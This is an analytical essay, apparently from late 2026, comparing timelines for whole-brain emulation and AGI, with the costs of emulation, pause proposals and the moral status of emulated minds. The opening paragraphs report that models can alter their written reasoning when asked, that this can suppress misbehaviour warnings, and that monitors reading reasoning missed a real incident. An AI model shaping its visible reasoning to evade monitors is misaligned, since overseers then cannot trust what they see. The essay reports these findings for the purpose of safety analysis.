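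In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra altered its written reasoning as asked in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The model may well behave better, but fewer warnings are weaker evidence of good behaviour as models get better at controlling what a monitor sees. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tried new monitors on its old incidents. The ones that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated.

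AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring is getting harder, but does not conclude that it has failed. In most of its tests, the model was explicitly told to hide something, and how often models do so unprompted is still unknown. For a ten-year forecast, though, the trend matters more than how hard monitoring is now.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 working with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement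 since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that pace held steady, the next ten years would bring as much progress as 19 years at the old rate.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them 12 times as productive, because individual productivity is different from a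 company's overall pace.

Readers also have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details might show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

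OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of another index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. The two companies' results may differ because the companies really differ or because their indexes do.

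The work OpenAI's agents can do alone has grown more clearly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the share of research tasks that agents complete without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. People still supplied most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some researchers credited the coding agent with useful suggestions.

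Older measurements are consistent with a speed-up but do not establish its size. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, notes that this length had been doubling every seven months and now seemed to double about every three and a half. If the change is not an artefact of the measurements, it would mean growth of roughly tenfold a year instead of threefold. In February 2026 METR (2026) also tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thought developers were probably faster than a year before, but the data gave little indication of how much faster.

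The pace of further progress depends on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of one that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the investigation. Some outsiders extrapolated anyway. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is a reason for caution, because a process with many steps speeds up only as much as its slow steps allow, as with the laboratory work in emulation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

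None of these measurements shows that current models pose a catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The worry is that models several years from now could pose such a risk if they improve faster than the methods for controlling them.

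### The view that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case against alarm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects, though large like those of electricity and the internet, to take decades to spread. A new method has to be made into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore think that what AI can do in a laboratory is a poor guide to how much power it has in the world. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, partly because a system would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with critical ones. They advise making society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

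Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. The autumn attacks mostly exploited weaknesses that resilience would have removed. Fears of secret mass manipulation also look overdone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. But a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved people's views by 21 points, so the study doesn't show that AI is bad at persuasion, only that covert persuasion had little effect.

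Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that individuals start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve, and argued that AI could speed up AI research long before the rest of the economy had adapted. Spending on AI has also grown quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration only reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Todd was unsure that it could continue to grow that fast.

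Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to take a long time to transform hospitals and courts, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be safe. Criminals adopted agents within months because they have no regulators and can tolerate failure. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened in testing or training, before anyone had decided to trust the systems. The idea that systems must first prove themselves in minor jobs depends on people being able to tell how they behaved there, which AISI found is getting harder. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right if the gains METR measured fade or don't carry over to work that is hard to check. Their view deserves a meaningful probability, and for this comparison it counts as a late AGI forecast.

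### What forecasters mean by AGI

Current forecasts are further apart than they were in 2023, mainly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years.

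In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) a broader question: when would AI outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation?

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | The thinking a typical person can do | 65% before 2028 |
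| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so accounting for the chance that it doesn't would push them later. The milestone is also strict because it includes the word "every". A system could do most of a laboratory's AI research and still fail the test because one profession was hard to automate, so the world might have dangerous AI for many years before the milestone arrived.

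It is also unclear whose dates to trust more. Legg and Hassabis see unreleased models, but their company gains from the belief that AGI is near. The panel has no such interest, but it answered in April and May, before METR published its findings on acceleration. As a rough correction for those findings, a milestone 24 years away at the old rate of progress would be less than 13 years away at 1.9 times that rate, or about 2039. This assumes that one company's speed on well-specified tasks holds everywhere and permanently, so 2039 only illustrates the sort of date a panel that accepted METR's estimate might consider.

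### The chance that emulation comes first

These forecasts can be combined with those for emulation in one calculation. The percentages below are invented but based on views already described. The early forecast for AGI is close to what people at the leading companies expect, and the late one uses the experts' median of 2050. The cautious forecast for emulation roughly follows Sandberg's main result when failed runs are included. The hopeful one gives a 50% chance of emulation by the late 2040s, the date Schons himself calls optimistic.

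| Period | AGI, early | AGI, late | Emulation, cautious | Emulation, hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 75% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| 2041–2050 | 7% | 23% | 13% | 40% |
| 2051–2060 | 3% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 2061–2080 | 2% | 17% | 30% | 15% |
| Later or never | 3% | 18% | 35% | 15% |

Emulation comes first if it arrives in some period and AGI arrives in a later one, or not at all. If both arrive in the same period, assume that each is equally likely to be first. Let $e_i$ be the chance that emulation arrives in period i, $a_i$ the chance that AGI does, and $A_i$ the chance that AGI has still not arrived when the period ends. Then, for emulations that arrive by 2080:

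$$P(\text{emulation first}) = \sum_i e_i\left(A_i + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i\right)$$

Take the 2040s with cautious emulation and late AGI. Emulation has a 13% chance of arriving then. AGI has a 50% chance of coming after 2050 and a 23% chance of coming in the same decade, half of which counts. The decade therefore contributes 0.13 × (0.50 + 0.115), or 8.0%. Adding up all the periods gives:

| | Early AGI | Late AGI |
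|---|---|---|
| Cautious emulation | 4.4% | 26% |
| Hopeful emulation | 8.5% | 45% |

Someone who takes the cautious view of emulation and can't choose between the two AGI forecasts would put the chance at about 15%.

The chance that emulation comes first depends much more on the date of AGI than on the date of emulation. Switching from the early AGI forecast to the late one makes emulation five or six times as likely to come first, while switching from the cautious emulation forecast to the hopeful one at most doubles the chance. Most of the 4.4% chance that emulation comes first falls in the second half of the century, in futures where AI has been held up for a long time. Emulation comes first and arrives before 2041 in only 0.4% of cases.

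Even these figures make emulation look more promising as a remedy than it is. They concern a generic emulation, and a copy of a particular trusted person would come later. They also compare emulation with AGI, but AI might become very dangerous, in biology for example, without meeting most definitions of AGI. On the late forecast, which a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor might accept, AGI still has a 27% chance of arriving by 2040, against 2% for cautious emulation. A 27% chance within 14 years is high enough that the danger needs attention now.

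### Why the two dates are not independent

The calculation multiplies the two forecasts together, which wrongly treats them as independent. An early AGI would help build emulations, so emulation would probably arrive sooner too. But that help can only shorten the gap between the two technologies, not reverse their order, because it starts once AGI exists. For example, if AGI arrives in 2031 and does so much of the laboratory work that the first emulation arrives in 2043 instead of 2065, emulation still comes 12 years after AGI.

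AGI's help in building emulation is easy to count twice. Many people would give emulation an even chance by 2050 because they expect AGI to build it. If they put that forecast into the formula with an early date for AGI, they get 8.5%, but in many of the futures the forecast counts, emulation arrives only because AGI came first. The input should be the date emulation would arrive if AGI never did. For these people, that may be closer to the cautious forecast, which gives 4.4%.

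AI tools that fall short of AGI can help researchers develop emulation before AGI arrives. The program PATHFINDER, for example, removed most of the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome. But these tools improve fastest in futures where AGI also comes soon. If AI stalls, researchers have more time to develop emulation but weaker tools. If the weaker tools cut the chance of emulation in every period by a quarter, the 26% in the table falls to about 20%.

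The effect of an AI delay on emulation therefore also depends on its cause. If current AI methods stop producing progress, emulation researchers lose much of the help they were counting on. If governments instead hold back the most capable systems, as some people now propose, researchers could keep the narrower tools that trace neurons and model their activity, and emulation would gain time without slowing as much.

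## What emulation could contribute once AGI is near: the 2026 estimates and the case for a pause

If governments held back the most capable AI systems so that emulation could catch up, they would need to know how long to wait and whether the emulations would be worth it. djbinder's 2026 memo is the most detailed attempt to answer both questions, and it also contains the estimate that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI about a day closer. djbinder concludes that emulation will probably not help with the arrival of AGI and that funding it early is probably a poor use of money. The memo's figures are rough, and its conclusions depend heavily on a few of them.

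### About a year, with superintelligent help

djbinder assumes that very advanced AI removes every delay that is purely intellectual. Software traces the neurons almost for free, and AI designs the experiments. What remains is work with tissue, most of which has to happen in order.

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments |
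| Mouse validation | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one mouse brain, running the emulation and correcting what goes wrong |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging about 1.2 million small blocks of tissue |
| Total without overlap | 7–20 months | |

djbinder gives six months as a very optimistic total and more than twelve as a realistic one. The memo's summary is gloomier, saying that emulation could follow AGI by several years but probably not by several months. A year is therefore best read as the fast end of what is plausible.

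Functionalization is the least certain stage, because it includes the slow rules by which connections change over hours and weeks. To learn these rules, technicians would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, wait, preserve it and measure its molecules. Each measurement destroys the neuron and costs perhaps $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

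Nobody knows which number is closer to what emulation needs, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. If the human brain has 1,000 types, a million measurements would allow 1,000 per type. That might be enough if researchers can study each type separately, but far too few if a neuron's learning also depends heavily on its neighbours, hormones and how well the animal has slept.

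AI might replace some of these experiments with detailed simulations of the molecules at a connection between neurons. Each simulation currently costs $20,000 to $2 million, far more than a laboratory measurement, but it records every molecule at every moment. Better algorithms could make the simulations much cheaper, but they can't shorten the time that laboratory experiments spend waiting for living neurons to mature.

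The estimate for the human scan looks optimistic too. djbinder estimates that imaging the brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes, whereas Dalrymple's 2023 figures imply about six million microscope-years. djbinder assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing type of microscope with the sharpness of another. Finishing in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes and $3–6 billion in parts, and factories now make only a few hundred comparable ones a year. Manufacturers would have to start building them while functionalization was still under way, before anyone knew which proteins the microscopes had to show.

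The timetable also includes no time to check the finished human emulation. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all change how a brain learns, and djbinder suspects that small errors in the learning rules could leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane". An emulation might seem normal for an hour but deteriorate over months. Even at five times human speed, watching it live through one year would take about ten weeks, and its builders would have to repeat the test after every major correction.

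A bigger problem is that this timetable assumes help from superintelligent AI. A moratorium that relied on the timetable would have to stop AI at a level high enough to do the intellectual work of emulation but low enough to be safe, and there may be no such level. Stopping AI earlier would make emulation take longer. Even with the most helpful AI in the earlier hypothetical example, the wait was nearly seven years. With today's tools, Schons's optimistic date is about 22 years away.

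### What one emulation would cost to run

A running emulation has to hold the state of every connection in memory. Most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a program can avoid much of the calculation by updating a connection only when a signal reaches it, but this doesn't reduce the memory needed. The central estimate by djbinder is about two million gigabytes, even with the weakest connections discarded. The estimate uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which holds 80 gigabytes. That means roughly 20,000 chips, which cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour each.

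The emulation could not think very fast either. The model updates every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time, and the calculation for each update takes about 11 microseconds. The chips would have 20 microseconds per update at five times human speed, but only 10 at ten times human speed, which is too little. At five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's plan would give each emulation 20 years of thinking instead of 4,000.

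| What $40,000 buys for an hour | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emulations | One, at one to five times human speed |
| Senior experts at $200 an hour | 200 |
| Copies of a current leading AI model | 1,250–2,500 |
| Copies of a larger model of 2028–2030 | About 200 |

An hour of emulated thought would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a living expert's time. djbinder also calculates that an emulation would cost about a million times as much as an AI model to write a 2,000-word document. That comparison is less useful because the value of an expert's work does not depend on its word count. The comparison with living experts weakens the case for emulation more, since they already have human values and their brains don't need to be scanned.

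Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million. By djbinder's estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 20 of them. Running all 20 would cost $7 billion a year, enough to hire about 17,500 experts at $400,000 each. Chips will get cheaper, but even if their price fell by 90%, emulated thought would still cost 4 to 20 times as much as human thought.

Engineers might further reduce the computing power needed by training a small neural network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs change over months. The safety objection to lo-fi emulation would also apply to such a network.

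### The value of arriving slightly sooner

djbinder sees no role for emulations if AI development continues freely, because AI would be cheaper and probably more capable by the time the first one ran. The calculation of what early funding is worth therefore assumes a global moratorium that starts once AGI exists. Researchers then build emulations with AI's help, and the emulations help make stronger AI safe.

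Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and funding before AGI shortens this by Δ months. The funding makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses in the interval between the earlier finishing date and the later one. The chance of that is:

$$V = e^{-h(T-\Delta)} - e^{-hT} \approx h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

If the moratorium is very fragile, it collapses long before emulation is ready in either case. If it is very stable, it outlasts both dates. The chance is highest when h = 1/T, meaning that the moratorium lasts on average as long as emulation takes. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this gives:

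$$V_{\max} \approx \frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

The saving of 0.3 months, or about nine days, comes from djbinder's guesses about how much of today's research would still be useful after AGI.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Share from an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months credited to the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
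| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

A later AGI gives the field more time to produce something useful, but it also makes $100 million a smaller part of the total.

A real moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable chance of collapse, so djbinder reduces the 0.9% to 0.3%. The next factor is a 1% chance that a moratorium happens and emulations are useful in it. This combines a 10% chance that emulations offer a safety benefit that nothing cheaper provides with a 10% chance that, in that case, world politics permits a moratorium. Finally, djbinder assumes that having emulations in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. Multiplying these gives:

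$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 0.03 \text{ basis points for } \$100\text{ million}$$

That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. At this rate, a billion dollars would reduce existential risk by 0.003 percentage points.

The result is proportional to both the chance of a useful moratorium and the months saved. The table shows the result for other guesses, in basis points per billion dollars, with the cost kept at $100 million.

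| Chance of a useful moratorium | 0.3 months saved | 1 month saved | 3 months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 25 | 75 |

djbinder considers 0.3 probably too low to justify the money but thinks 1.5 might be enough. Someone who gives a useful moratorium a 5% chance, and agrees with everything else, would therefore reach a different conclusion. That chance is the product of two guesses, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

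### Where the estimate may be too low

If a long moratorium began before AGI, AI would not be available to redo most of the early research, so work done now would save more time later. Suppose emulation takes 22 years (264 months) and early funding shortens this by two years (24 months). The highest possible chance that the funding makes a difference is then 24/(2.718 × 264), or 3.3%.

But saving two years would also cost more than saving nine days. If it cost $1 billion and the other assumptions stayed the same, the benefit would be about 0.11 basis points, twice what djbinder estimates for spending $1 billion but still low. A stable moratorium would also remove the urgency, since governments determined to wait could pay for emulation themselves.

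Emulation research might do more good by making a moratorium more likely. Governments may be more willing to hold AI back if they know what they are waiting for, an effect that djbinder's formula leaves out. Suppose a $100 million programme raised the chance of a useful moratorium from 1% to 1.05%, and the moratorium had a 37% chance of lasting until emulation was ready. That increase alone would be worth about 1.8 basis points per billion dollars, six times the original estimate. There is no evidence for the 0.05-percentage-point increase, but even an effect too small to measure could outweigh everything in the formula.

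Trusted human minds might also be worth $40,000 an hour if people could not trust AI to check other AI, however cheaply AI did the job. djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because developers can see much of what happens inside a language model and test it thoroughly. AISI's finding that models are getting harder to monitor weakens this argument.

It would be harder for an emulation to outperform living experts, because it would have to do something that 40 to 200 of them could not. For example, it could work at five times their speed during an emergency, and researchers could restart it from the same saved state to see whether it gave consistent answers. An emulation would be most useful for a problem on which only a handful of people in the world can make progress, because twenty copies of one of them might achieve more than thousands of other experts.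 Some mathematical problems are like this, but mathematics is also one of the things AI now does best.

djbinder is sceptical of two more ambitious uses. One is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. Since even a common drug can change someone's personality, a much larger change to the brain could easily damage the values it was supposed to preserve. The other is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. Researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing. An emulation might still reveal what a person would come to believe after decades of reflection, but that is also the behaviour that would be hardest to copy accurately and check.

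The most practical objection is that the first few grants could be much better than average. By djbinder's own figures, the first $10 million saves half as much time as $100 million does:

| Spending | Months saved | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 |

djbinder may also undervalue slow laboratory work. If researchers spent $100 million on a million neuron measurements before AGI arrived, and the measurements turned out to be the right ones, they might save a whole three-month round of experiments. A 10% chance of that gives an expected saving of 0.3 months, the same as djbinder's estimate. A 50% chance gives 1.5 months and raises the value to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. However, these experiments would investigate how neurons learn, which is the knowledge that critics of emulation research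 least want AI developers to have.

### Proposals that would buy time

Proposals to slow or stop AI differ greatly in how much time they would provide. The most extreme comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through that transition.

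Such a treaty would give emulation all the time it needed, but it might also make emulation illegal. A cluster of 20,000 high-end chips can be used either to run a brain emulation or to train AI, so inspectors would have to allow the emulation and make sure nobody used the machines for anything else. Genetic engineering avoids this problem, but the geniuses would need about two decades to grow up, which is close to Schons's optimistic estimate of the time until a human emulation.

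In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a review process. The pause has no fixed length, so it could end within a year if the agency worked quickly, or last many years if officials could not agree on what counted as safe. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Other countries could continue developing advanced AI, although the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

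The bill's summary defines superintelligence to include AI systems that match human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. A faithful emulation of a capable adult would match those abilities, so if a copied brain counts as an AI system, the ban would cover the technology that some people hope a pause would make possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump, who would also have to sign any version the next Congress passes, has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

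Amodei wants to slow AI without stopping it. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

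He also wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule.

| Measure | Length | Share of a 12-month emulation project |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | 4% |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | 12% or more |
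| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days | 16–25% |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Until the new agency is ready | Unknown |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Unlimited | All of it |

These delays are too short for emulation to arrive, though Amodei intends them for ordinary safety work. Even a 90-day wait would cover only a quarter of an emulation project that needed superintelligent help, and about 1% of one that relied on today's tools. A pause by the United States alone that used up its whole lead over China would last six to twelve months, which reaches only the faster half of djbinder's range.

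Another part of his proposal could last much longer. He wants the government to block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds until their safety and security have improved enough. If safety research stalled, the block could hold back the strongest systems for years.

Critics doubt that even the short delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. In October, an investor document had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example for its rivals, and considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. A treaty that had to hold for years would need outside inspectors, and a company that sets its own dates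 provides little practice for outside inspection.

### What waiting would cost

A long pause would also harm people who would have lived longer with superintelligent medicine. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom estimates this harm to people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would increase this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching now would give them longer lives on average unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

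The more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, safety research cuts the risk by a steady percentage each year while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The best delay, in years, is:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the current risk of catastrophe and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years.

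Bostrom does not apply this to emulation, but the same assumptions show how useful emulations would have to be. Suppose people wait t years, after which emulations reduce the risk from AI from p₀ to p₁. If s = e^(−t/40) is the share of today's people still alive, waiting breaks even when:

$$1400(1-p_0) = 40(1-s) + 1400\,s\,(1-p_1)$$

The last column of the table is based on a different view, that only humanity's survival matters, and on the assumption that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year.

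| Wait for emulation | Life expectancy, AI risk starts at 20% | Life expectancy, AI risk starts at 50% | Survival of humanity, AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Must fall to 18% | Must fall to 49% | Must fall to 19.9% |
| 7 years | Must fall to 5% | Must fall to 41% | Must fall to 19.4% |
| 22 years | No level is low enough | Must fall to 15% | Must fall to 18.2% |

If emulations are any real help, a year's wait has little downside, whether one cares mainly about people alive today or about humanity's survival. A 22-year wait would leave people alive today much worse off unless AI is extremely dangerous, but it is easy to justify for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. The disagreement about long pauses is therefore partly about ethics, so better forecasts would not settle it.

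Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Many people also care about future generations, who would never exist if AI caused extinction. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves this perspective out and says that his results alone do not support any particular policy. Another reader noticed that, under the basic model, killing 97% of people to give the remaining 3% very long lives would also count as an improvement if the gain in total years were large enough. Most people would find that monstrous, which is a good reason not to judge policies by average life expectancy alone.

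Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. Emulation would almost certainly not arrive within the shorter pause, but it might just arrive within the longer one. In djbinder's formula, early emulation funding is also most valuable when the pause is about that long.

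A pause could go wrong in ways these calculations leave out. Bostrom mentions that research might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Emulation makes this last problem worse, because the cheaper chips that would make emulations affordable would also make it more dangerous if the moratorium collapsed.

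### Medicine and the moral standing of emulations

Some work related to emulation is worth doing whether or not it reduces the risk from AI. The world spends roughly $30 billion a year on neuroscience, mostly on disease, and much of what doctors need to know would also help people build emulations. For example, antidepressants and sedatives affect the molecular machinery that controls how neurons learn. Discovering how a sedative stops one type of neuron from forming memories would be useful to medicine even if nobody ever emulated a brain. Maps of healthy and diseased mouse brains could also show which connections a disorder destroys first.

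This argument supports some parts of emulation research better than the whole. Medicine has little need for a complete scan of one dead person's brain, which would cost billions, because samples from many patients would reveal more about a disease. If AGI arrives soon and speeds up medical research, the benefit of starting now will also be limited to the years before AGI takes over that research, though those years may matter most to patients who are already ill.

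The moral standing of emulations needs attention early too, because the question arises with animal emulations, before anyone emulates a human. Djbinder and Bostrom leave it out of their calculations. On Schons's optimistic dates, a mouse emulation could be running in the 2030s, and a simple one might cost about $40 an hour to run at djbinder's prices. At that rate, a laboratory could run almost three years of mouse life for $1 million, and it could restart the same animal thousands of times from a saved state.

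Nobody can say with confidence whether an emulated mouse would feel anything. If experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, a faithful emulation should feel what a mouse feels, because it reproduces those effects. But it might feel nothing if experience depends on living tissue. Behaving like a mouse in tests would not show that the emulation has feelings, since both views predict the same behaviour.

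This uncertainty is a reason for some precautions. If a program can feel, treating it carelessly could cause a vast amount of suffering because it is so easy to copy, whereas unnecessary care would waste some research time. But precautions could also harm animals if they force scientists to go back to experiments on living ones. A reasonable start would be to silence the neurons that carry pain whenever an experiment doesn't need them, limit unnecessary copies, and decide beforehand what signs of distress would end a run. Laboratories could adopt such rules for emulated fish and mice long before any law required them.

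Early emulations may need more protection than accurate ones. A model with the wrong learning rules could enter states that no living brain can reach, and it might suffer without showing it in a way its builders recognised. If a human emulation turned out badly, there would also be no living original to go back to.

Human emulations would raise further questions about consent. A volunteer could agree before death to let researchers run copies, but a copy might change its mind after a few months of work. If it had the right to refuse, the people relying on it for AI safety could lose a trusted researcher at a critical moment. If it didn't, they would be forcing a person to work and perhaps deleting that person afterwards. The cheaper imitations that djbinder considers could make the consent problem worse, since producing enough training data might mean putting an emulated person through years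 of experience.

Lawmakers are already writing rules that could apply to emulated minds, probably without considering them. The new agency Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which by their definition could include an emulated person of ordinary intelligence. Congress could settle the question now by stating whether "system" includes a copied human brain.
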